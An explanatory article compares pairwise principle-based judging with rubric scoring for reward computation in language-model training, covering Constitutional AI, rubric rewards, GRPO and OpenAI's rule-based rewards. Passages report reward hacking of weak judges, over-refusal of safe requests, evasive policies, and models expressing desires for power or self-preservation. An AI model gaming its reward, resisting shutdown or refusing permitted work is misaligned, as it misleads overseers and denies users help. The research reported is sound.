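# Comparing two responses under a principle or scoring one against a rubric: two ways to get a training reward from a language-model judge

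## How a language-model judge's answer becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a number called a reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that it writes high-reward responses more often. A program can check the answer to a math problem or programming task and assign the reward, but it can't check whether a letter is tactful or whether medical advice leaves out something the patient needs to know. For such tasks, developers often have a second language model grade the responses.

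The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that evaluates its responses is called the judge, though some papers write "verifier" or "grader". Developers use the judge in two main ways. They can give it two responses to the same prompt and a principle, which is a general written statement of what makes a response better, and ask which response follows the principle more closely. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic with comparisons of this sort. Or they can give the judge a single response and a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements, usually weighted, that the response either meets or misses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rewards from rubrics at Scale AI for medical and scientific questions. Comparing two responses is called pairwise judgment, and scoring one response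 without seeing any other is called absolute scoring, or pointwise scoring in most papers.

### From one prompt to an update

Suppose a user asks for a note of at most 25 words to a neighbour, Marta, whose dog barks at night. The policy writes several notes, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge evaluates the rollouts, a few lines of code turn its verdicts into one number per rollout, and the training algorithm uses those numbers to update the policy. This process repeats with new prompts many thousands of times.

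Much of the recent work on rubrics uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. Any such algorithm needs a baseline, that is, some idea of how good a response to expect, so that it can tell a good rollout from an ordinary one. The older method, PPO, trains a second network about as large as the policy to predict this. GRPO does without the second network and takes the average reward of the group, meaning all the rollouts from the same prompt. If the group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

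$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes every word of that rollout more probable in future, a negative one makes every word less probable, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. Two further terms limit how far a single update can move the policy and hold it near a reference model.

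Suppose the policy wrote four notes to Marta, which received rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update reinforces the best note, discourages the worst, and neither reinforces nor discourages the other two.

### Why only differences within the group matter

If the rewards are instead 0.54, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.46, the advantages are exactly the same as before. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, sets out this property formally. It therefore does not matter if a judge marks every note a tenth too high, as long as no score is capped at the top of the scale, because GRPO uses each reward only relative to the others in its group.

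A judge's scores therefore need to show reliably which of several answers to one prompt is better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out this requirement in *Tournament-GRPO*, where they say that a plausible score for each response on its own is not enough. If a judge gives all the notes 8 out of 10, the scores may look sensible, but every numerator in the formula is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this for tasks with right and wrong answers, and the same arithmetic applies to grades.

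Near-ties in reward are worse than ties. If seven of eight rollouts earn the same reward and one earns slightly more, the higher-scoring one receives an advantage of +2.47 and the others −0.35 each. *Many Right Answers* derives these figures and shows that they don't depend on the size of the lead, so a lead of one hundredth of a point has the same effect as a lead of one whole point. The policy gets an equally hard push whether the lead reflects a better note or the judge's mistake on a minor criterion. When the true differences are about as small as the errors in the reward, the errors determine the direction of the push.

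Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as one variant of GRPO does, softens this effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a drawback: prompts on which almost every rollout fails and a few succeed then carry less weight, and the model may have the most to learn from those prompts. If the judge gives every rollout for a prompt the same score, the model still learns nothing from that prompt, so the judge still has to distinguish between rollouts.

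### The same two notes, judged both ways

Here are two of the notes. Note A: "Hi Marta, your dog has been barking after midnight most nights this week, and I have early shifts. Could you bring him inside after ten? Thanks, Jo." Note B: "Hi Marta, your dog is lovely, but the nights have been rather noisy lately. Any help would mean a lot. Jo."

Under a principle, the judge receives both notes and an instruction such as "Choose the note that would do more to solve the problem without souring relations." It answers A or B. Most readers would probably pick A, since it tells Marta what to do. But the principle includes two aims without ranking them, so a judge that puts more weight on warmth could pick B and still follow the instruction.

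With a rubric, someone decides beforehand how much each criterion counts. The table below uses four made-up criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to items they labelled essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3).

| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific request | 1.0 | met | missed |
| Names the barking as the problem | 0.7 | met | missed |
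| Stays courteous | 0.7 | met | met |
| Has at most 25 words | 0.3 | missed (27) | met (21) |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Note A earns 2.4 out of 2.7, or 0.89, and note B earns 1.0 out of 2.7, or 0.37.

The two scores show that A beats B, whereas a verdict of "A" doesn't show which requirements either note met, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. But the scores cover only what whoever wrote the rubric thought of. Note B's kind word about the dog earns only the courtesy credit that A also gets, even if that kind word would have won Marta over. Note A also wins comfortably despite not following the user's request for 25 words.

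The rubric score can go straight into the GRPO formula, but a letter has to be turned into a number first, and developers have several ways to do this. Bai and colleagues collected a large set of verdicts and trained a preference model on them, which gives any single response a number. Reinforcement learning then used those numbers, with no further verdicts from the judge. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the judge compared every pair of rollouts during training, and each rollout's reward was its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. A note that beats two of its three rivals gets 0.67. The same note would get less in a group of better notes, so Yang and colleagues do not use the curve of these rewards to tell whether a policy is still improving. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight rollouts and 120 for sixteen. Choosing one rollout as an anchor and comparing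 each of the others with it takes fewer comparisons.

### Two choices that the usual contrast runs together

In the example, going from the principle to the rubric replaced a comparison with an absolute score and one overall verdict with four separate ones. Either change can be made without the other, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) treats "relative versus absolute" and "holistic versus criterion-wise" as separate distinctions. A holistic judgment is one overall verdict, whatever text guides it. In a criterion-wise judgment, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula outside the judge combines them.

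All four combinations exist. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with two of them. In RaR-Explicit, the judge checks each criterion and a weighted sum gives the reward, as in the table above. In RaR-Implicit, the judge receives the same kind of rubric but gives the whole response a single holistic rating from 1 to 10. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, uses the remaining combination, comparison on each criterion. The judge writes criteria to suit the differences between two responses, then marks the pair on each criterion from −2 (the first response is clearly worse) to +2 (clearly better), and code takes the weighted average.

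| | One holistic verdict | A verdict on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two responses | Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | Open Rubric System (Jia and colleagues) |
| Absolute score for one response | RaR-Implicit (Gunjal and colleagues) | RaR-Explicit (Gunjal and colleagues) |

For Marta's notes, a judge in the lower left cell might give A an 8 and B a 5. In the upper right cell, using the same four criteria, a judge could mark A against B as +2 on the request, +2 on naming the barking, 0 on courtesy and −1 on length. The weighted average is 3.1 divided by 2.7, or +1.15 in favour of A.

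Many studies change both dimensions of this table at once and credit the result to one of them. Yang and colleagues report pairwise win rates next to both "explicit" and "implicit" absolute scores. The win rates differ from the implicit scores only in whether the judge compares responses, but they differ from the explicit scores in the number of verdicts too, so a gap there has two possible causes. Crediting the wrong one can be a serious mistake. In *CriterAlign* (2026), which tested judges on human preferences between pieces of code, accuracy was more than eleven points higher when the judge applied criteria by comparing responses than when it applied them to one response at a time, though the criteria came from different sources. Someone who saw only the weaker result could easily have blamed the criteria.

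A method's name doesn't reliably indicate how its judge works either. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) and cites the constitutional AI paper for it, but this baseline scores single responses against a fixed rubric, which puts it in the bottom row. The Reference-Likert baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards* is harder to place because the judge sees a reference answer beside the rollout but grades only the rollout. Since the reference answer is the same for every rollout, this is closer to absolute scoring than to comparing rollouts with each other.

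Studies also differ in some smaller settings. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes "analytic" rubrics, which grade each dimension, from "atomic" rubrics, or checklists, which consist of yes-or-no items. Both belong in the right-hand column. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adds that a judge can deliver its verdicts in a separate call for each criterion or all in one batched call. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the choice of criteria from how the verdicts are combined, and runs controls that vary only the combination while holding the criteria and the training algorithm fixed. Controls like these are worth looking for when a study claims that one format is better.

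### What would count as an answer

Three questions matter to a developer who has to choose a format.

A judging format gives a steady training signal if the judge ranks the same rollouts the same way when it evaluates them again, and if the reward gaps between rollouts are larger than the variation between repeats. Wide gaps alone are weak evidence, since random scores would produce them too. Li and colleagues therefore measured the spread of rewards within a group and also checked the rewards against blind preference rankings of the same responses. They also found that scores from a fixed scorer bunch together as training proceeds, so a test on the untrained policy's responses cannot establish which format is steadier. The best evidence would come from training runs that differ only in the form of the judgment, with a different judge evaluating the finished policies.

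The two formats may differ in how well they resist position bias and length bias. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour whatever stands in a certain place in its prompt, and length bias is its tendency to favour longer responses regardless of quality. To measure position bias in pairwise comparison, an experimenter swaps the two responses, changes nothing else and counts how many verdicts flip. Rubric scoring has no second response to swap, but the criteria also have an order, so a fair test shuffles them. To measure length bias, the experimenter pads a response without adding content and checks whether the verdict changes. These results show which format resists bias better only if the same judge evaluates the same responses in both, since otherwise one format may look better only because its judge was better.

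The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues have 7 to 20 items per prompt. One way to test which format handles that many criteria better is to hold the responses fixed, lengthen the list, and measure whether the verdict on each item stays accurate. A training run must also show that the policy improves on the whole list, not just the easy items. The number of judge calls matters too. With 16 rollouts and 20 criteria, a separate call for each verdict means 320 calls per prompt. Judging all of a rollout's criteria in one call reduces that to 16, provided the judge remains accurate.

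## Comparing two responses under a principle: the constitutional AI method

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful. People still judged which answers were more helpful, but a language model labelled answers for harmlessness, guided by 16 short principles that the researchers called a constitution.

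Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers under a principle and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The second stage, reinforcement learning, started from this fine-tuned model and used comparisons between pairs of responses.

### From two responses to a label

The researchers had 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest. The model from the first stage wrote two responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning later started from this model, so the labels covered the kind of text the policy writes, at least early in training.

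A separate model acted as the judge. It received the conversation, one principle, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). The prompt ended with "The answer is:", so the natural next word was a letter. A few worked examples in the same format came before the question. One of the two responses has to come first, so position bias can affect the judge's choice.

For each comparison, the researchers drew one of the 16 principles at random. Many of the principles overlap. One is to choose the response that sounds more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say. Another is to choose the less harmful response, but not one that is "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Several include more than one quality, such as "helpful, honest, and harmless", without ranking them.

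A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To label each comparison, the researchers took the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to one. Suppose the judge compares the two notes to Marta and gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.15, with the remainder spread over other words. The label for A is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

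Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and they suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. A judge is well calibrated if the options it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. They tested a 52-billion-parameter judge on 438 comparisons and described its calibration as reasonably good.

### From labels to a reward

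The researchers then trained the preference model on these labels. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe this step. The preference model scores the two responses independently, and a cross-entropy loss pushes the better response's score above the other's. If the scores are s_A and s_B, and p is the label for A, the usual form of this loss is

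$$L = -p\,\log \sigma(s_A - s_B) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(s_B - s_A), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is smallest when σ(s_A − s_B) equals p, which happens when the score gap s_A − s_B is ln(p / (1 − p)). A label of 0.80 gives a gap of 1.39, and a label of 0.50 gives a gap of zero, so the judge's confidence affects how far apart the scores end up.

The same formula applies when the principle changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose a principle about being helpful gives note A a label of 0.80, while a principle about being cordial gives it 0.40. If the training data contains many pairs like this one, with half labelled under each principle, the loss is smallest at the average label, 0.60, and the gap shrinks to 0.41. The preference model is not given the principles, so it learns a blend of them, weighted by how often the researchers drew each one and how confident the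 judge was when applying it.

Bai and colleagues trained one preference model on the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response. During reinforcement learning, the reward was this model's score for a single response, so computing it required no second response and no principle.

Constitutional AI therefore compares responses when it makes the labels and uses absolute scores when it trains the policy. Yang and colleagues instead computed win rates by having the judge compare rollouts during training. Using the judge only for labelling also saves compute, since about 965,000 of the roughly 1.28 million prompts used in reinforcement learning played no part in the labelling.

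The drawback is that the preference model stays the same while the policy changes. As training continues, the policy may write responses unlike any in the labelled pairs, and the preference model's scores for them become less trustworthy. This happened when Bai and colleagues trained a policy for too long. They suggested updating the preference model during training with new comparisons of the current policy's responses. With an AI judge, a developer could automate this process.

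### Letting the judge reason first

Bai and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge reasons step by step before answering. For this they used their helpful assistant as the judge, since it wrote better reasoning than a model that had not been trained to be helpful. On the 438 test comparisons, reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate. Sampling five chains of reasoning and averaging the resulting probabilities improved accuracy slightly more.

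But when the judge reasoned first, it had usually stated its choice by the end of its reasoning, so the soft labels gave that option a probability near 1 even when the decision was close. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. The table below applies the formula above to made-up probabilities.

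| How the label is made | Label for A | Score gap with the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label without reasoning | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Hard label | 1 | no limit |
| After reasoning, unclamped | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| After reasoning, clamped to 20–80% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| After reasoning, clamped to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% improved the results slightly. Clamping to 40–60% improved them further, and the researchers used that range for their main results. Since nearly all the probabilities had been close to 0% or 100%, most of the clamped labels must have been exactly 40% or 60%, so they recorded which response was preferred but not how strongly.

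Clamping the harmlessness labels to a narrow range may also have helped to balance them with the human helpfulness labels used to train the same preference model. The helpfulness labels are all-or-nothing, so they push the model's scores far apart, and unclamped harmlessness labels would have pushed about as hard. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What the 2022 experiments found

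Bai and colleagues report that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model "notably more robust" than using one principle for every label, but they give no figure for this. They did measure the effect of the number of principles in the first stage, where the model rewrites its own answers, and found no significant difference in how harmless the rewritten answers were. They expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which would help reinforcement learning, but did not measure the variety. Rewording some principles to discourage overreaction also seemed to improve the policy's behaviour, though they judged this informally too.

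The evidence on the judge's accuracy is firmer. The 438 test comparisons combined 221 older ones, on which models already scored well over 90%, with 217 harder ones that the researchers wrote to test subtler kinds of harm. In some of the new ones, the correct choice was a harmless and helpful answer over an evasive one. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest judges came close to the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that judges with more than 52 billion parameters would match it. That forecast was about the models of 2022 and is weak evidence of how accurate a current judge would be.

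Crowdworkers evaluated the finished policies by chatting with two models at once and choosing the better response at each turn. The researchers converted more than 18,000 of these choices, covering 24 model snapshots, into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The constitutional AI policies scored significantly higher on harmlessness than policies trained on human feedback. Letting the judge reason before choosing a response made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

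Part of that lead may come from the instructions. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over one that dodged the question, if both were equally harmless. The rival policy was trained on human labels collected earlier, without this instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably favored evasive responses. The rival policy had therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge it. The result still shows that AI comparisons can train a working assistant, but it is weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones.

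### One general principle or several specific ones

Rubric criteria are usually more specific than principles, so a difference between the two methods might come from that specificity rather than from comparing responses. Kundu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, varied the text while still comparing responses. They wanted to discourage five traits in an assistant's answers: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. For each trait, they wrote four specific principles and drew one at random for each comparison.

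Their alternative was one general idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", expressed as nine differently worded questions, such as which response poses less of a threat to humanity. The researchers again drew one question per comparison. They noted that averaging the judge's answers over all nine might give better labels, but they did not test this because of the extra computation.

The cleanest test compared two preference models of 175 billion parameters, trained on the same questions and response pairs but with labels based on either specific or general principles. The researchers counted how often each model scored a harmless answer above a risky one on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items. The model trained with specific principles did a little better on average. The other came close on some traits but did badly on the desire for an identity, where it favoured the harmless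 answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the link between this trait and the good of humanity is less obvious.

On these nine sets, the general principles worked well only for the largest preference model, and performance jumped sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

The preference models trained with general principles beat the one trained with specific principles on two broader tests. One test used 500 pairs on which four crowdworkers had all agreed about which response was more harmless, and the other used the 438 comparisons from the earlier paper. One of the general-principle models, trained on a wider set of 97,706 questions, also detected ordinary harmful content better than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Specific principles therefore helped with the traits they named but worked less well than general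 ones for harms they left out. A rubric could have the same weakness, although this experiment did not include one.

Kundu and colleagues also trained three policies from the same starting point, with the same prompts, for 500 steps each. The policy trained on general-principle labels and human helpfulness labels was about as helpful as a policy trained with the 2022 method and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. A second policy trained without the helpfulness labels became steadily less helpful and turned evasive after about 250 steps.

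These runs are weaker evidence about the effect of a principle's wording than the tests of preference models, because the runs differed in more than wording. The labels for the 2022-style policy came from different prompts, were produced after step-by-step reasoning, and were clamped to 40–60%. The researchers rounded the general-principle labels to 0 or 1 when they mixed them with the helpfulness labels. Rounding alone can change the size of the score gaps considerably, as the table above shows.

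In the same experiment, relative and absolute judgments appeared to conflict. The general-principle policies were no more harmless than the 2022-style policy when crowdworkers compared responses, but they scored better when a model rated the harmfulness of single conversations from 0 to 4. Kundu and colleagues attribute the difference to evasive answers. The crowdworkers had instructions to penalise evasion, whereas a refusal to engage can score as perfectly harmless on the 0–4 scale.

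A general principle also leaves more to the judge's interpretation. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model takes its idea of what is good for humanity from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to spot before release. More specific wording leaves less to interpretation, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a trained model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

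### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with constitutional AI since 2023, at first with a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 it published a replacement, a constitution of more than 20,000 words that includes reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic said at the time that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023, that it uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses".

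The most specific description of the reward comes from Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author. In Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), an episode of the AI and law podcast *Scaling Laws*, she explained that during reinforcement learning a developer can give a model the full document and "a couple of different responses", and ask which is more in accordance with the constitution. The model reasons about the question, and its answer supplies the reward. The judge still compares responses in pairs, but it receives the whole constitution, whereas the 2022 judge received one randomly chosen sentence. Askell described what a developer "can" or "might" do, and added that Anthropic would probably publish more about its methods.

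*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes other uses. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents about the constitution and on example conversations that follow it, then applies reinforcement learning in a range of settings. Anthropic also uses a preference model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this model performed poorly in an experiment to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in test scenarios that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal. The researchers used a judge to keep only example transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the preference model's score worked even worse.

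The researchers were choosing examples for the model to imitate, which is a different task from computing a reward, so the apparent advantage of checking one specific requirement over relying on a general score may not carry over to rewards. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for scenarios in which an AI acts on its own, and at the time of Claude 4, most of the data for this kind of training came from ordinary chat. They also list finding a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution as remaining work.

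These statements show that Claude ranks responses using the constitution and that Anthropic has continued to use a preference model. One can reasonably infer that the rankings help train that preference model, as in 2022, but the statements don't confirm it. They also don't show what share of Claude's reward comes from comparisons, or whether Anthropic also scores single responses against lists of criteria.

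Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they compare Claude to an experienced professional who does not need "rigid checklists". They also grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. The passage is about how Claude should make decisions, so it doesn't settle how to compute a training reward. A developer could share this view of good behaviour and still use a checklist to compute part of the reward.

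### What the training runs varied

Bai and colleagues changed who supplied the harmlessness labels and whether the judge reasoned before answering. Kundu and colleagues changed the principles and, in their training runs, several other settings. In both papers, every preference model that supplied a reward was trained on comparisons. Neither group trained a policy with the same judge, prompts and principles but with each response rated separately, so their results don't show whether comparing responses made any difference.

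Bai and colleagues also had a model that rated the harmfulness of single conversations from 0 to 4, a scale that Kundu and colleagues later used. The model was trained on human ratings, and Bai and colleagues used it only to evaluate finished policies. They warned that its scores might not be well calibrated, because crowdworkers may have had different ideas of what counts as a 3.

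## Scoring one response against fixed criteria: the rubric method

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) criticized constitutional AI for using guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which let the judge decide what counts as harmful. They argued that a company that runs a chatbot needs detailed rules about which requests to refuse and in what style. They wrote such rules as yes-or-no statements about a single response and turned the judge's answers into a reward. Most work on rubric rewards came later but follows much the same plan.

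### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues called their yes-or-no statements propositions. Two examples are that the response contains a short apology and that it criticises the user's request or moral values. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the request. The ideal response to a request for help with a crime is a brief apology and a refusal, with no lecture. If the user instead asks the model to classify a hateful sentence, the ideal response classifies it, and a refusal is a fault.

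The judge received a separate prompt for each proposition, and the researchers used its probabilities for "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely the proposition was to be true. They also combined these estimates into probabilities for broader classes, such as an ideal response or one with disallowed content. This gave 18 to 23 numbers per response, depending on the kind of request. The total reward was

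$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{pm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where the φᵢ are those numbers, the wᵢ are their weights, and R_pm is the score from a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness. The policy's reward therefore combined an absolute score on specific rules with a score learned from comparisons.

The researchers fitted the weights to data. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses whose ranking followed from the rules. For a request that deserved a refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones, and one with the forbidden content. The researchers then looked for the weights that made the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs in which response a ranks above response b:

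$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\bigr)$$

The loss for a pair is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the other, so only pairs in the wrong order or less than one point apart affect the weights. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify one specific feature, such as an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Their largest judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 93.6% of propositions, though the researchers had also used these 518 labelled responses to tune its prompts. The smallest judge agreed on only 43.8%. These figures cover only narrow questions, so they don't show how much less accurate the same judge would be at a broad rating or a comparison.

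Their other argument was that a preference model can fail to learn instructions from labelled examples. Their first policy trained on human safety comparisons refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the labelled examples for safe requests included a refusal, so the preference model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. They had to add refusals to the data and train again. Under rule-based rewards, a needless refusal lowers the reward directly. This is a good argument against putting a preference model between the judge and the policy, as constitutional AI does, but not against comparison itself, because a judge can also compare rollouts during training without a preference model.

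Members of the team then evaluated the finished policies without knowing which was which.

| Safety training | Responses with no disallowed content | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 1.9% |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 3.0% |

The rules made the policy safer with few extra refusals. But Mu and colleagues compared it with a policy trained on human labels and did not train one on an AI judge's comparisons, so the result doesn't show that rules work better than comparisons under a principle. They also expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as essay writing, and suggested using human preference data for qualities like overall coherence.

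### Where the criteria come from

Some criteria come straight from the prompt, like the 25-word limit on the note to Marta. Chen and colleagues call these task-grounded, and distinguish them from criteria based on professional knowledge or on the model's earlier responses. The last two kinds usually come from an expert, a stronger model or a set of human preferences.

The main template for expert-written criteria is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of the 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties then wrote a rubric for each one. Together the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Another 34 "consensus" criteria, each validated by several physicians, cover critical behaviour such as telling someone to seek emergency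 care. They apply to 3,671 of the conversations.

Each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), and the judge decides on each one independently. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that a typical conversation has 11 criteria and that OpenAI checked the judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts. Rubrics in other fields can be much longer. In the four expert-written datasets that *Rubricon* (2026) compares, the average rubric length ranges from 7.4 to 30.5 criteria.

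Expert time is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write the criteria. The model received a question and a reference answer and could write up to 20 items, but it averaged 7.5. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the essential items are to apply the right formula and to recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours. An important item is to explain why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first.

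Criteria can also come from preference data. *OpenRubrics* (2025) shows a model the responses that people preferred and rejected, asks for criteria that tell them apart, and filters out rubrics that don't reproduce the original preference. *CDRRM* (2026) first has a model build a profile of each response, then asks for a short set of criteria that explains the difference. Both methods derive the criteria from comparisons, even if a judge later applies them to one response at a time. Any bias in the original preferences, such as favoring long answers, could therefore end up in the rubric.

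The evidence on which source of rubrics is best is mixed. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a gap of roughly 27 points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics with the same judge. But in training runs by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer did about as well as those written by physicians. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies that differed only in the source of their training rubrics, and no source was best on every test. Rubrics written by Gemini gave the highest score on one set of difficult science questions, while rubrics from the third round of a bootstrapping procedure gave the highest score on a general knowledge test.

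### How the judge marks a criterion

In the simplest version, the judge reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, and writes "yes" or "no". Developers can also use the judge's probability of "yes" as a score between 0 and 1, as Mu and colleagues did. A third option is a probe, a small classifier that uses the judge's internal activations instead of its written answer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared all three in a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o's verdicts on science answers as the standard. On macro-F1, which weights met and missed criteria equally, written verdicts scored 0.44, probabilities 0.45 and the probe 0.84. The small model's activations evidently contained much of the information needed to judge the answers, but its written verdicts didn't reliably reflect it.

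Marks can have more than two levels. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows half credit. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe software that also handles ordered scales, unordered categories and a "cannot assess" verdict. They tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. On four criteria with ordered levels, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so it can't show that such criteria are more reliable in general.

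The choice of judge can matter a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on the same responses.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
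| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

The weaker judges mostly err by giving credit where the panel gave none. Only some responses get this undeserved credit, so over a long run the policy can learn to write responses that get it. Under GRPO, the extra credit would do no harm if every rollout gained equally. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues.

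### Turning the marks into one number

The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use allows for faults as well as merits. Criterion k has a positive weight wₖ if it describes something desirable and a negative weight if it describes a fault. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the description fits the response and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

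To score a response, add the weights of the merits it has and the faults it avoids, then divide by the total weight of all the criteria, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric for the note to Marta assigns +5 to a specific request, +3 to saying when the dog barks and −4 to a threat. A note earns the last 4 points by not containing a threat, so the maximum is 12. A note that makes the request and contains no threat, but doesn't say when the dog barks, scores 5 + 4 = 9 out of 12, or 0.75. If the same note also threatens to call the police, it scores 5 out of 12, or about 0.42.

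Other developers subtract points for faults and divide by the total of the positive weights alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this and then sets any negative result to zero, as do Rao and Callison-Burch. HealthBench also subtracts points for faults, but lets a single conversation's score go below zero. The table applies both approaches to four notes, all of which omit when the dog barks.

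| Note | Credit for avoiding faults | Faults subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Request, no threat | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Request and threat | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| No request, no threat | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Threat only | 0 | −4/8 = −0.50, or 0 if negatives become zero |

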